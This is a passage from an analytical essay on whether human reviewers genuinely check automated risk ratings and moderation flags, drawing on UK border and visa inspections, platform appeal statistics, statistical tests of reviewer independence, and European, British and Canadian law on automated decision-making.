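Officers at the British border receive much less feedback than TikTok's moderators. In October 2025 Tuckett's inspectorate surveyed staff of Border Force, which runs the border controls, about their work refusing entry. It received 520 full responses, 70 per cent of them from people who usually worked at airports.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| The initial training course hadn't given them the skills for refusals work | 56% |
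| Their mentor had given useful guidance and feedback | 78% |
| They didn't feel adequately supported in their responsibilities | 32% |
| Guidance on refusals was hard to find | 42% |
| They had received no feedback on their refusals work in six months | 68% |

The published results don't include a response rate, and officers with complaints may have been more likely to answer. Even so, most respondents valued their mentors, and only a third disagreed that they had adequate support.

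Managers and internal reviews confirmed some of the criticism of the training. New officers no longer had to pass the initial course, and managers said some who reached the ports were below standard. Border Force planned to restore the pass requirement in January 2026 and was redesigning the course.

New officers also got little practice at handling refusals, because managers kept them at the passport desks and gave refusals to experienced colleagues, who could finish them faster. This kept queues moving, but an officer who rarely handles refusals will find it harder to justify one when she has doubts about a traveller.

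An officer needs a manager's approval to refuse someone. Some respondents questioned whether the managers who signed off refusals had enough experience to judge them, and managers themselves reported inadequate training. Tuckett's inspectors found that a manager at the right level had authorised all 100 of the refusals they examined. This confirms that officers followed the procedure, but the sample contained only refusals, so it couldn't include cases in which a manager had overruled an officer who wanted to refuse someone. Only two of the files recorded a later review.

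Refusing a traveller takes more work than admitting one, and it keeps an officer away from the desk when managers may want them back. Tuckett warns that staff may consciously or unconsciously avoid refusals unless they seem absolutely necessary. A warning on the screen could then have less influence, because accepting the traveller's explanation may be the easiest way to deal with it.

### Contractors and civil servants

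British visa and border staff are usually in a stronger position than outsourced moderators to disagree with a system, though their advantage is larger in some respects than in others.

| | Outsourced moderators | British visa and border staff |
|---|---|---|
| Job security | The client can move the contract, and some work permits depend on the employer | Civil service employment in Britain, with local or short-term contracts for some visa staff |
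| Authority | Comes from the platform's own rules | Comes from immigration law, with a manager's approval for some decisions |
| Training | Often a basic orientation, with two weeks reported at TikTok | Formal courses and mentoring, though many border officers found the course inadequate |
| Feedback on decisions | Frequent scores at TikTok | Often little or none |

A visa officer who disagrees with a rating can argue that the immigration rules require her to assess the application itself. A moderator lacks this legal argument and can cite only the platform's rules, which the platform can change and its auditors interpret.

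Training differs in content as well as length. The visa officers Neal's inspectors met had received classroom training on confirmation bias and took an online course on unconscious bias every year. They could explain how a routing decision might influence them. The experiments with faces suggest that knowing about such an influence may not protect people from it, but an officer who has heard of confirmation bias at least knows what to check for.

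Job security varies within the visa service too. Of the roughly 1,230 staff Neal lists at eight decision-making centres, about 500 were local employees on the terms of the country where they worked. Not all of them decided applications, but those who did might have had less protection than a colleague doing similar work in Croydon.

Short contracts don't put the same pressure on everyone. Many of Croydon's fee-paid officers were retired civil servants who already knew visa work and could choose their own days. One of them could probably dispute a red rating with a manager without risking much. A moderator whose work permit depends on her job has much more to lose by arguing with an auditor.

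## How often reviewers overrule the system

Reviewers do disagree with the system despite these pressures. Wagner would count this as evidence of agency, because under his criterion of authority, someone who very rarely departs from the machine's answer probably has too little. But a reviewer's record of decisions doesn't show whether she agrees with the software because she defers to it or because both are right.

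### What agreement can show

Suppose software and a reviewer each decide whether a post breaks a rule. The software is right with probability q and the reviewer with probability h. If they make their mistakes independently, they agree when both are right and when both are wrong:

expected agreement = qh + (1 − q)(1 − h)

If a reviewer and the software are each right 90 per cent of the time, and the reviewer ignores the software's decisions, they should agree on 82 per cent of posts (81 per cent where both are right and 1 per cent where both are wrong) and disagree on the other 18 per cent.

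The formula assumes a yes/no question, so two wrong answers are always the same. It also assumes that neither judge is more accurate on some posts than on others, and that a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. The last two assumptions don't hold for real posts, since a sarcastic comment, for example, is hard for both software and people. Agreement somewhat above 82 per cent is therefore normal even if reviewers never defer to the software.

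The table compares four pairs of judges.

| Software right | Reviewer right | Their mistakes | Agreement | Software's mistakes that the reviewer corrects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | Independent | 82% | 90% |
| 97.4% | 97.4% | Independent | 95% | 97% |
| 90% | 90% | Mostly shared | 95% | 25% |
| 90% | 50% | Independent | 50% | 50% |

The two middle pairs both agree on 95 per cent of posts, so the agreement rate alone can't distinguish them. In one pair, two very accurate judges reach the same answers separately. In the other, both judges are wrong on 7.5 posts in 100, compared with 1 in 100 if their mistakes were independent, so the reviewer catches only a quarter of the software's errors.

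If an auditor also knows how accurate the reviewers and the software each are, agreement well above the expected rate shows that they share mistakes. The reviewers may be deferring to the software, or both may lack the same information, such as the photograph of the wasps' nest. The software may also have learned its mistakes from earlier decisions by the same reviewers.

The reviewer in the last pair who tosses a coin disagrees with the software half the time and would easily meet Wagner's standard. She corrects half of the software's mistakes but also overturns half of its correct answers.

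The software has flagged every post in the moderator's queue, so q is the share of flags that are right. In the earlier example with a million posts, that share was 20 per cent. A moderator who is right 90 per cent of the time should approve about 26 per cent of those flags. If she approved half of them, she would be overruling the software half the time but still wrongly removing at least 30 of every 100 posts in her queue.

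For the same reason, the passenger-data analysts may still approve too many hits, even though they drop more than four in five.

### Croydon's red and green applications

The best published count of how often decisions agreed or disagreed with a rating comes from the visa office in Croydon. The Independent Chief Inspector obtained the outcomes of the office's visit visa applications for January and February 2017, sorted by the colour the streaming tool had given each one.

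| Rating | Share granted | Visas granted (about) | Refusals (about) | All applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 96.36% | 13,070 | 490 | 13,560 |
| Amber | 81.08% | 2,970 | 690 | 3,662 |
| Red | 48.59% | 3,120 | 3,300 | 6,421 |

Croydon's officers overruled the rating in just over 3,600 decisions, or 18 per cent of those on green and red applications, by refusing about 490 green applications and granting about 3,120 red ones. This figure leaves out amber applications because an amber rating suggested neither outcome.

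The figures for people applying to settle in Britain are even less consistent with rubber-stamping. Croydon granted 72 per cent of the settlement applications rated red and only 62.5 per cent of those rated amber, the reverse of what you would expect from the ratings. The inspectors don't give the number of applications, so the percentages could be based on only a few cases.

These figures also contradict what a manager later told Neal's inspectors when comparing the tool with its replacement: "Under the old system, red was refuse and green was issue". In Croydon in early 2017, almost half of red visit applications succeeded. The manager may have been thinking of another office, or of how people talked about the colours.

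The table shows that officers did not strictly rubber-stamp the colours, but it doesn't show how much the colours influenced them. Officers were 14 times as likely to refuse a red applicant as a green one. The tool may have been good at finding weak applications. Officers also gave amber and red applications extra checks, which would have uncovered some forged documents that they would have missed in green files. And some officers may have read a red file less generously than they would have read the same file without a colour.

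All three could have happened at once. Officers refused 51 per cent of the red applications. If officers who saw no colours would have refused 45 per cent, the rating would have caused about 410 visa refusals in two months, and the table would be the same.

Overall agreement doesn't help much here. Officers' decisions matched the green or red rating 82 per cent of the time. By coincidence, two independent judges who are each right 90 per cent of the time would agree equally often. If officers had ignored the colours and granted visas to 81 per cent of each group, their actual average across both, they would still have matched the rating in 61 per cent of cases, because most applications were green and most applicants got a visa. The remaining 21 points show that colours and decisions were related, which a good tool, biased officers or both could explain.

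Officers who granted red applications may not have overruled the tool. The Home Office defined red as a greater likelihood of refusal, and officers refused about half of these applications. An officer who grants a visa when the forecast chance of refusal is 50 per cent hasn't contradicted the forecast. The count of 3,600 relies on reading the colours as verdicts, which the Home Office always denied they were.

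The green column gives more reason to worry about rubber-stamping. Officers granted about 13,070 green applications, more than half of all their visit visa decisions in those months, and managers didn't have to check any of them individually. If 5 per cent of green applicants should have been refused, officers wrongly granted at least 180 visas, but if only 3.6 per cent should have been, they may have made no mistakes. We can't tell from the outcomes alone which percentage is closer to the truth.

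### The file check of 2022–23

CARS, the later routing tool, doesn't predict whether an officer will refuse an application, so there is no simple count of decisions that went against it. Instead, Neal's inspectors went through the 100 randomly chosen files in which they had checked the routing and looked for signs that the routing had affected the outcome.

In 81 of the 100, they were completely satisfied that there was no evidence of this. In the other 19, the officer wrote in the case notes that they had taken the routing into account.

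Officers told the inspectors that this was a standard note they were expected to use. It meant only that they had registered whether the case was complex or non-complex. The inspectors thought the wording conflicted with the guidance on confirmation bias. The Home Office replied that officers had to record the routing so that an auditor could see that someone of the right grade had decided the case.

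An auditor needs to know the routing and the officer's grade, but the officer could record both without claiming to have considered the routing. It is also odd that an expected note appeared in only 19 files. Only some offices may have used it, although the inspectors don't say so.

The 19 files therefore can't be counted as 19 cases of influence. Case notes are unreliable evidence of confirmation bias, so the other 81 files don't prove that those officers decided independently. An officer whom the routing had made suspicious would probably write about gaps in the applicant's bank statements and might sincerely believe that nothing else had mattered.

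The inspectors also watched officers at work and asked them about the tool. Senior officers didn't appear to consider the routing when deciding complex cases. A junior officer said, "We look at the case and don't trust the CARS". Another officer said they didn't need to know the tool's output, because their job was to judge whether the application was credible.

Managers had a different view of the routing. They wanted caseworkers to see the information about known risks and have the confidence to decide for themselves, since someone unaware of a risk might decide wrongly. This is reasonable. If an office has recently found forged payslips from a certain employer, an officer who looks harder at the next payslip from that employer is using evidence well. Such influence is harmful only if it makes decisions worse, for example by leading the officer to refuse someone whose payslip is genuine.

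The sample also shows that ordinary quality checks reveal little about independence. A manager or colleague had reviewed 16 of the 100 decisions, and the inspectors had concerns about the quality of two of those reviews. The people doing these reviews see the application together with the decision already made, so they can find errors but may also be swayed by their colleague's answer.

### When users appeal

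The EU's database of moderation decisions leaves out the flags that moderators reject, so it has no equivalent of the Croydon table. The nearest public figure for platforms is how often they reverse a decision after a complaint, which the DSA requires large platforms to report.

Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. The platforms that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints and fully or partly reversed 17.7 million of the original decisions, or 39 per cent. The European Commission puts the reversal rate at 30 per cent for the 165 million decisions that users have appealed since the Digital Services Act began to apply. Platforms may now be reversing a larger share of decisions, or the two totals may cover different services.

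The rates for individual services vary enormously.

| Service | Complaints, second half of 2025 | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |

These are not error rates, so they don't show that YouTube's moderation is nearly five times as accurate as TikTok's. The people who appeal are not a random sample of those whose posts a platform has removed. A spammer whose software posts 10,000 links a day is unlikely to contest each removal, while a shop that loses its best-selling product has a strong reason to appeal. The shop may also send a safety certificate that the platform hadn't seen before, in which case the first decision was reasonable given the evidence available at the time.

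Two platforms can wrongly remove the same share of posts and still have very different reversal rates, because wronged users may appeal more often on one than on the other. Suppose each platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, and its reviewers decide every appeal correctly. On both platforms, 5 per cent of the users whose posts broke a rule appeal, so 45 appeals fail. On the first, half of the wronged users appeal, so reviewers reverse 50 of the 95 appealed decisions, or 53 per cent. On the second, the appeal form is hard to find and only a tenth of the wronged users appeal, so reviewers reverse 10 of 55, or 18 per cent. The second platform has the lower reversal rate but leaves 90 wrongly removed posts down, compared with 50 on the first.

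The rate is also lower when many appeals are hopeless. In the same half-year, YouTube suspended about 1.5 million users from its complaint system for making manifestly unfounded complaints, far more than any other platform in Maynard's tally. This could help explain its rate of 9.6 per cent. But YouTube itself decides which complaints are unfounded, so the suspensions could also be a sign that it is reluctant to reverse its decisions.

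The reversal rate depends heavily on whether it is measured against all removals or only those that users contest. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* states that the company removed 175 million videos worldwide from October to December 2025 and reinstated 8.4 million after further review. That is 4.8 per cent of removals, whereas 46 per cent of European complaints succeeded. The two figures cover different places and periods, but most of the gap probably arises because users contest only a small share of removals. The true error rate could be higher than 4.8 per cent, since many people whose videos TikTok wrongly removed will not have complained.

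An appeal also tests something different from Wagner's claim, which is about whether the reviewer who receives a flag can and does reject it. A user appeals after the platform has acted, and either a moderator or software may have made the first decision. Social Media Today reports that in the first half of 2026 software made 94 per cent of the 104 million removals in TikTok's DSA report without human review. If appeals to TikTok draw on a similar mix, most of its reversals correct software and are little evidence of whether its moderators defer to flags. On a platform where people approve most removals, the same reversal rate would be evidence that the first reviewers had missed mistakes their colleagues could catch.

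Users can take a dispute to an independent body, but very few do. Maynard counts 14,989 such disputes in the half-year, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. The independent bodies ruled against the platform in 85.5 per cent of the 7,770 disputes they decided.

That figure is even less representative than the internal rates, because someone who keeps going after losing an appeal probably has a strong case or a lot at stake. It also leaves out disputes that a body has accepted but not yet decided, and a platform can increase their number by not cooperating. According to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*, YouTube had sent no content for examination to the centre, which is one of these bodies. The centre had decided only 29 of more than 340 eligible YouTube disputes when it reported.

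### What happened when moderators went home

In March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, YouTube and Facebook sent most of their moderators home and relied more on software. If those moderators had simply been approving the software's decisions, their absence should have made little difference to which posts the platforms removed.

By YouTube's own figures, it removed about 6 million videos in the first quarter of 2020 and more than 11 million in the second. Appeals roughly doubled, to about 325,000, which was still just under 3 per cent of removals. But the share of appeals that succeeded rose from about a quarter to about a half, so the number of videos reinstated on appeal roughly quadrupled.

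The higher success rate of appeals is the most informative of these changes because it suggests that a larger share of the removals were wrong. The rise in removals could simply mean that software works faster than people. Before the pandemic, moderators had presumably been rejecting many of the kinds of flags that YouTube now acted on automatically.

Other things also changed between the two periods, though. YouTube had chosen to accept more mistakes to avoid leaving harmful videos up, and it may have acted on flags that it wouldn't previously have sent to a moderator. People stuck at home may also have uploaded different videos and had more time to appeal. The figures support the view that YouTube's reviewers made a difference, but they don't show what share of flags those reviewers used to reject.

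Facebook's removals for suicide and self-harm fell from about 1.7 million pieces of content in the first quarter to about 0.9 million in the second, while its removals for hate speech rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million. The company attributed the rise largely to improving its detection software and extending it to more languages.

The fall in self-harm removals shows that Facebook needed moderators, but not necessarily their judgement. If the company required a moderator's approval for every such removal, sending the moderators home would have stopped removals even if they had always approved every flag without reading it.

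YouTube's evidence is more useful on this point because reviewers who merely rubber-stamped the system's decisions wouldn't have prevented wrong removals. The same comparison isn't possible for Facebook, which had so few reviewers that it cut back the option to appeal. A drop in the number of restored posts would therefore reflect its staffing more than its accuracy.

### Better tests of independence

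The most direct test would be to plant cases with known answers among the real ones. Airports already test baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. A platform could take posts that several experts have judged carefully, attach correct flags to some and incorrect flags to others, and count how often moderators overrule each kind.

Both kinds are necessary. A moderator who rejected every flag would get a perfect score on a test made up only of wrong ones. The two results can be combined in a measure that W. J. Youden proposed for medical tests in 1950:

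J = share of wrong flags rejected + share of right flags accepted − 1

J is the share of wrong flags a moderator rejects plus the share of right flags she accepts, minus 1. A moderator who approves every flag scores 0 (0 + 1 − 1), and so does one who decides by coin toss (0.5 + 0.5 − 1), even though she overrules the software about half the time. A flawless moderator scores 1, and one who rejects 80 per cent of the wrong flags and accepts 90 per cent of the right ones scores 0.7. Unlike the overrule rate, J doesn't automatically change when the proportion of wrong flags in the queue does.

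A reliable result requires a fair number of planted cases. If a moderator rejects 40 of 50 wrong flags, her true rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67 to 89 per cent. An employer should therefore be cautious about judging one person on a few cases, but could soon find out whether wrong flags get through by pooling a whole team's results.

The tests also have to resemble ordinary work. If moderators can spot the planted posts, they will take more care over them. If the experts chose only posts they could all agree on, the test will miss the ambiguous ones, where a flag probably has the most influence. The method would be even harder for visa offices, which would have to invent applicants with believable jobs, bank accounts and travel histories.

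Another approach is to put randomly chosen unflagged posts into the queue. Moderators who don't know which posts were flagged can't defer to a flag, and they may find violations the software missed.

This takes a lot of time when violations are rare. In the example with a million posts, 2,000 of the 975,800 posts scoring below 60 broke a rule, or about one in 490. A platform that wanted to find 20 of them would have to review nearly 9,800 posts, which would take one moderator about 98 hours at 36 seconds per post. The platform could save time by taking more of the sample from posts that scored just below the threshold, where missed violations are more likely, and correcting for the uneven sampling when it estimates the total.

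A random sample on its own measures the software's misses better than the reviewer's deference. To measure deference, the platform could show the same unflagged post to two groups of moderators and tell only the second group that it was flagged. If 10 per cent of the first group and 25 per cent of the second remove it, the flag accounts for the difference. The experiments with labelled faces used a similar method. The platform would have to keep these test decisions from affecting the users who wrote the posts.

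For visa applications, the simplest method is to have a second officer decide the case without seeing the rating or the first officer's decision. The Home Office already has a system for reviewing a tenth of visit visa decisions, so it could hide this information in some of those reviews without adding many new ones.

Officers will sometimes disagree even without a rating, so the direction of the disagreements matters more than their number. Suppose second officers disagree with the first officers on 100 of 1,000 red applications. If they grant 50 that the first officers refused and refuse 50 that the first officers granted, this looks like ordinary variation. If they grant 90 and refuse only 10, this suggests the rating made the first officers too strict.

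The strongest version would also hide the rating from the first officer on randomly chosen files. Croydon decided 6,421 red visit applications in two months. If it had hidden the colour on half of them, a difference of more than about 2.5 percentage points between the two refusal rates would probably not have been due to chance. The hypothetical six-point effect that denied 410 people a visa would have been easy to detect. With only 100 files, the difference would have had to reach nearly 20 points.

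Croydon would have needed to give both groups the same extra checks to isolate the influence of the colour. It would also have had to suspend the rule requiring a manager's approval to grant a red application, since that rule would have revealed the colour to the officer. Under the later system, officers could guess the routing from their own grade, because complex cases go to senior staff. The Home Office would have to give some senior officers a mixture of complex and non-complex cases without telling them which was which.

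Even a large difference between the two groups would show only that the rating changed decisions. To find out whether it improved them, someone would have to establish the right answer in the disputed cases, for instance by having each file read by a third officer who has no target to meet.

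## When the law treats a reviewed decision as automated

Someone whose post has disappeared or whose visa application has failed can't run an experiment on the reviewer and has to rely on legal rights. Some of these rights apply only if no human really took part in the decision. Wagner worried that an organisation could remove those rights just by having a person sign off on the decision.

### Article 22 and the token gesture

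Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a decision that rests solely on automated processing of personal data and has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with that person, if a law authorises it and protects the person's rights, or if the person has explicitly consented. The person can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind the decision. In the contract and consent cases, they can also put their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

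Human involvement alone does not take a decision outside Article 22. In 2017 guidance that Wagner quotes, the Article 29 Working Party said that human oversight had to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needed the authority and competence to change the decision and had to consider all the available data. Without this standard, all these protections could be avoided by having a clerk click "approve" 2,000 times a day.

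The gap is narrower than Wagner's article sometimes suggests, because regulators already regarded a rubber-stamped decision as solely automated. But their guidance doesn't bind courts, and someone still has to show that the reviewer didn't really assess the case.

Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data-protection regulator, wanted organisations' monitoring reports to identify reviewers who routinely agreed with a system and couldn't show that they had genuinely assessed its output. Their decisions might count as solely automated. The ICO also wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding the system, but a moderator with half her pay at stake is unlikely to have that confidence.

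This test improves on Wagner's criterion of authority because a reviewer can agree with an accurate system without fault if she can explain her decision. Croydon's visa officers might have struggled to do so. They granted nearly all green applications in early 2017, and many of the notes that inspectors sampled there were incomplete or generic. The GDPR didn't apply until May 2018, and the sample wasn't limited to green applications. Even so, these grants come closer to the ICO's description than the refusals of red applications do.

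### When the score is the decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered how the law applies when one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

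A German court asked whether the score could itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court of Justice said it could, reasoning in three steps:

1. The word "decision" in Article 22 is broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay a loan.
2. Software alone had produced that probability.
3. The score significantly affected the applicant, because a low one led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases.

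The Court wanted to close a loophole. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation, and the bank generally couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* points out that the credit agency, as well as the lender, must now comply with Article 22.

The judges largely avoided the question of rubber-stamping by finding a decision at an earlier stage, where no human was involved. They didn't ask how long a bank employee spent on a file or whether she had the authority to grant the loan anyway. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* draws the practical lesson that the bank employees' involvement didn't matter, since they followed the scores almost every time.

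The ruling's reach beyond credit is less certain. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the Court of Justice relied on the German court's finding about "almost all cases". In another case, someone would have to prove how heavily the reviewers relied on the score. The argument about the loophole also assumed that one organisation produced the score and another made the final decision. The Home Office both rates and decides visa applications, so it can't say that another organisation has the explanation.

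### Testing a visa rating and a moderation flag

Croydon's figures show how demanding the SCHUFA test could be. Officers refused only about half of the red applications, not almost all of them. In the earlier hypothetical, the colour caused about 410 of those refusals, or one in eight. That would be a serious injustice to those applicants, but a court would probably hesitate to say that the rating played a determining role. A test designed for scores that nearly everyone follows can miss a moderate bias that affects many decisions.

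The green applications look more like the SCHUFA case, because officers granted nearly all of them. But a high grant rate doesn't show that officers drew strongly on the colour, and successful applicants have no reason to look for better evidence.

An applicant could instead challenge the routing, since applications that CARS classed as complex tended to take longer. A delay of a few days is probably not a significant effect, but it might be if it caused the applicant to miss a parent's funeral.

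The GDPR can also cover moderation, because posts and accounts contain information about identifiable users. In the example with a million posts, competent moderators rejected 80 per cent of the software's flags, so the flags didn't determine the outcome. The Indian moderator's work is much closer to an automated decision, because she had to delete every highlighted word. If she did this to a European user's profile, the main dispute would be whether the effect was serious enough for Article 22. Losing one joke probably wouldn't be, but losing an account used to sell furniture probably would.

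Other rules apply to much of border screening. When EU police process data to prevent or investigate crimes, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 applies instead of the GDPR and has its own restriction on automated decisions. Canadian visa decisions come under Canadian law. The EU's AI Act and Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making may add general oversight duties.

### What passenger-data analysts must do

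The EU's rules on human review are more specific for passenger records. In June 2022, the Court of Justice ruled on a challenge to Belgium's passenger data law by the Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group (C-817/19). The court upheld the Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive but interpreted it narrowly. Because analysts had found so many false matches among the hits, the judges considered the quality of individual review essential to the whole system.

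The PNR Directive already required this review, and it forbade the authorities to take decisions with adverse legal effects solely because of automated processing. The judgment spelled out what the check involves:

- The Passenger Information Unit must give its analysts clear rules and objective criteria for checking whether a hit is correct and whether the automated processing discriminated.
- Analysts may pass a hit on only if their review gives reasonable grounds to suspect involvement in terrorism or serious crime.
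- The unit must document the processing so that others can verify its lawfulness.
- If the analyst and the software reach different results, the authorities must give preference to the analyst's.

The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that change the risk criteria without human intervention, partly because it might be impossible to explain why such a system had selected a passenger. A passenger who goes to court must be able to challenge the criteria, subject to national security limits.

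These rules reverse the Canadian default, under which a suspicion stands unless the analyst finds a reason to drop it. Under the European ruling, the analyst needs a reason to pass someone on, and should drop the case if the search is inconclusive. Lazy review therefore leads to unnecessary stops in the Canadian system but is more likely to miss offenders in the European one.

The judgment sets no minimum review time and no expected rate of dropped hits, so an analyst could still fill in the required record without much thought. It also makes the analysts' review the main safeguard. An airport officer who searches everyone the unit refers may have little independence, as Wagner says, but that need not make the process unlawful if an analyst properly examined each case first.

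### Complaints about moderation

The Digital Services Act requires human involvement when users complain about a platform's decision on their content or account. Users have six months to complain, free of charge. Under Article 20(6), the platform must decide these complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and "not solely on the basis of automated ...".

The DSA allows a platform's software to make the first decision to remove a post by itself, provided the platform tells the user that it used automation. This is compatible with Article 22 of the GDPR if the DSA counts as a law that authorises automated decisions and provides safeguards, but that interpretation is not settled for every kind of moderation. The arrangement also has a practical basis, since requiring a person to approve every removal of spam would take up staff time on decisions that few users dispute,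 and could lead to the rubber-stamping that the requirement was meant to prevent.

Other EU laws go further for some content. When a platform blocks an upload for copyright reasons and the user complains, the Copyright Directive requires a human to review the decision. The regulation on terrorist content requires safeguards for technical measures, in particular human oversight and verification.

For moderation, the DSA closes much of the gap that worried Wagner, because users have the right to reasons and the right to complain whether a person or software made the first decision. A platform can't avoid these obligations by having a moderator click "remove" after the software has effectively decided.

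But Article 20(6) creates a new uncertainty, because "under the supervision of" staff could mean that a person decides each complaint, or that a few people oversee software that handles most of them. TikTok received 15.4 million complaints in the second half of 2025. If each took 30 seconds to review, TikTok would need about 128 people working eight hours a day for 125 days. At ten minutes each, it would need about 2,570. A large company could therefore afford human review of every complaint if the reviews were brief, but much less easily if reviewers had to read the whole thread and the user's explanation.

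### Why Canadian courts look at the officer's reasons

In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), a man who was refused a work permit argued that the decision was based on artificial intelligence because the officer had used Chinook, the spreadsheet tool for processing applications. The International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* reports that Justice Brown rejected the argument because the evidence showed that an officer had made the decision.

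The judge accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input, according to the passage that BC Injury Law quotes, but he considered its use irrelevant. CILA's *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the Use of Assisted Decision-Making Tools* quotes his explanation that a contrary ruling would "elevate process over substance". On judicial review, a Canadian court usually asks whether the decision was reasonable and the procedure fair. If an officer's reasons deal properly with the evidence, the decision can stand regardless of the tools she used to reach it.

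In a later case, the applicant argued that notes in the casework system showed that Chinook 3+, a newer version, had made the decision before the officer opened the file. Such timestamps could be strong evidence of rubber-stamping. But the Federal Court of Canada found the point's significance unclear, said it invited speculation, and returned to whether the decision was reasonable and fair.

In *Mehrara v Canada* (2024), two Iranian applicants for study permits or a related visa argued that the Chinook software had made the procedure unfair and had fettered the officer's discretion, as Otchengco explains. They would have faced the same difficulty if they could point only to the use of the tool. An official fetters her discretion when she treats a policy or recommendation as binding instead of deciding for herself, so this doctrine is close to Wagner's idea. The court found the refusals unreasonable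 anyway, but it gave applicants little help in finding out about the software. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes how much they were entitled to know as "not much at all".

Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* uses another 2024 case, *Espinosa Cotacachi*, to show that speculation about a tool's influence isn't enough. Yet applicants who can't learn how the tool works, or what the officer saw, can offer little else. The ICO's 2019 approach is more favourable to applicants because the ICO expects the organisation to show that its reviewers made genuine assessments.

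The Canadian approach still protects some people. A judge who finds that an officer ignored a bank statement can overturn the refusal without working out whether the officer, a colleague or the spreadsheet caused the error. The approach works less well when the written reasons look adequate but don't reflect how the officer decided. When Chinook supplies standard wording, adequate reasons are weak evidence that the officer thought about the case.

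The same approach makes Canada's automated triage hard to challenge, because an applicant the model does not approve receives an officer's reasons, and the court reviews those reasons rather than the triage. Law360 Canada still describes *Haghshenas* as the leading authority and says that later cases have reaffirmed it.

### Britain's new test

In Britain, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was produced by profiling, such as predicting a person's behaviour from their data. An officer who mostly confirms a risk rating would find it harder to meet this standard than one who uses software only to find a file.

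The Act also makes automation easier. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and isn't retroactive. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they inform people, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin. Nationality can reveal or closely track ethnic origin, though it isn't itself classed as sensitive data.

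This could reduce rubber-stamping, because an organisation that may openly let software decide has less reason to employ someone to pretend to make the decision. It still has some incentive to do so, since the four safeguards don't apply to decisions with meaningful human involvement.

The Act treats security bodies differently. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), as amended, sets the law-enforcement rules, which use the same test of meaningful involvement but cover only adverse effects. For reasons such as public security, police and similar bodies can omit the usual safeguards if they reconsider the decision, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable. For the intelligence services, a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated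 if an officer had that opportunity but never used it, which is almost exactly the loophole Wagner described.

Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that declare whether particular kinds of case have meaningful human involvement. Such regulations could provide useful certainty, for instance by stating that a reviewer who sees only a score isn't meaningfully involved. They could also let a government declare its own caseworkers' involvement meaningful without testing how those caseworkers work.

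In March 2026, the ICO published draft guidance on the new rules, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*. A companion page, *What are the ADM safeguards?*, distinguishes human involvement before a decision from human intervention afterwards. Only involvement before the decision can take it outside the rules. A visa office couldn't treat an automatic refusal as a human decision just because the applicant might later ask someone to review it.

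According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*, the reviewer should be trained to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks. Under the draft, designing or building a system doesn't count as meaningful involvement, because designers act before there is any real case to decide. By the same reasoning, the official who writes a risk profile for CARS isn't meaningfully involved in each visa decision it affects. The Colombian police cartoon is less clear, because a reviewer had looked at a real copy before adding it to the bank. But she never considered the later users' posts, so the ICO would probably regard their removal as automated.

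This guidance is still in draft. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the consultation closed on 29 May 2026 and that a statutory code, which courts must take into account, was unlikely to take effect until 2027. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, which gives the regulator reason to clarify the test.

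### Who answers for a mistake?

Wagner's strongest claim about liability, that police officers are personally liable for mistaken searches, goes too far as a general statement about Europe. In Germany, for example, the constitution normally makes the state liable when an official breaches a duty to a member of the public. The state can recover the compensation it pays from the official only for intentional wrongdoing or gross negligence.

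An officer might still face disciplinary proceedings over a search, or prosecution if he assaults a passenger. But an officer who politely searches the wrong suitcase because of a false hit is unlikely to be held personally liable. The state also has duties under the passenger-records ruling, including giving analysts proper criteria.

In visa cases, the applicant challenges the government, and the usual remedy is a new decision. In *IRCC officer failed to come to grips with Iranian girl’s application*, Schmitz (2024) reports that Canada's Federal Court overturned the refusal of a 16-year-old's application to attend high school in Canada. The judge ordered a different officer to reconsider her application quickly but imposed no penalty on the first officer.

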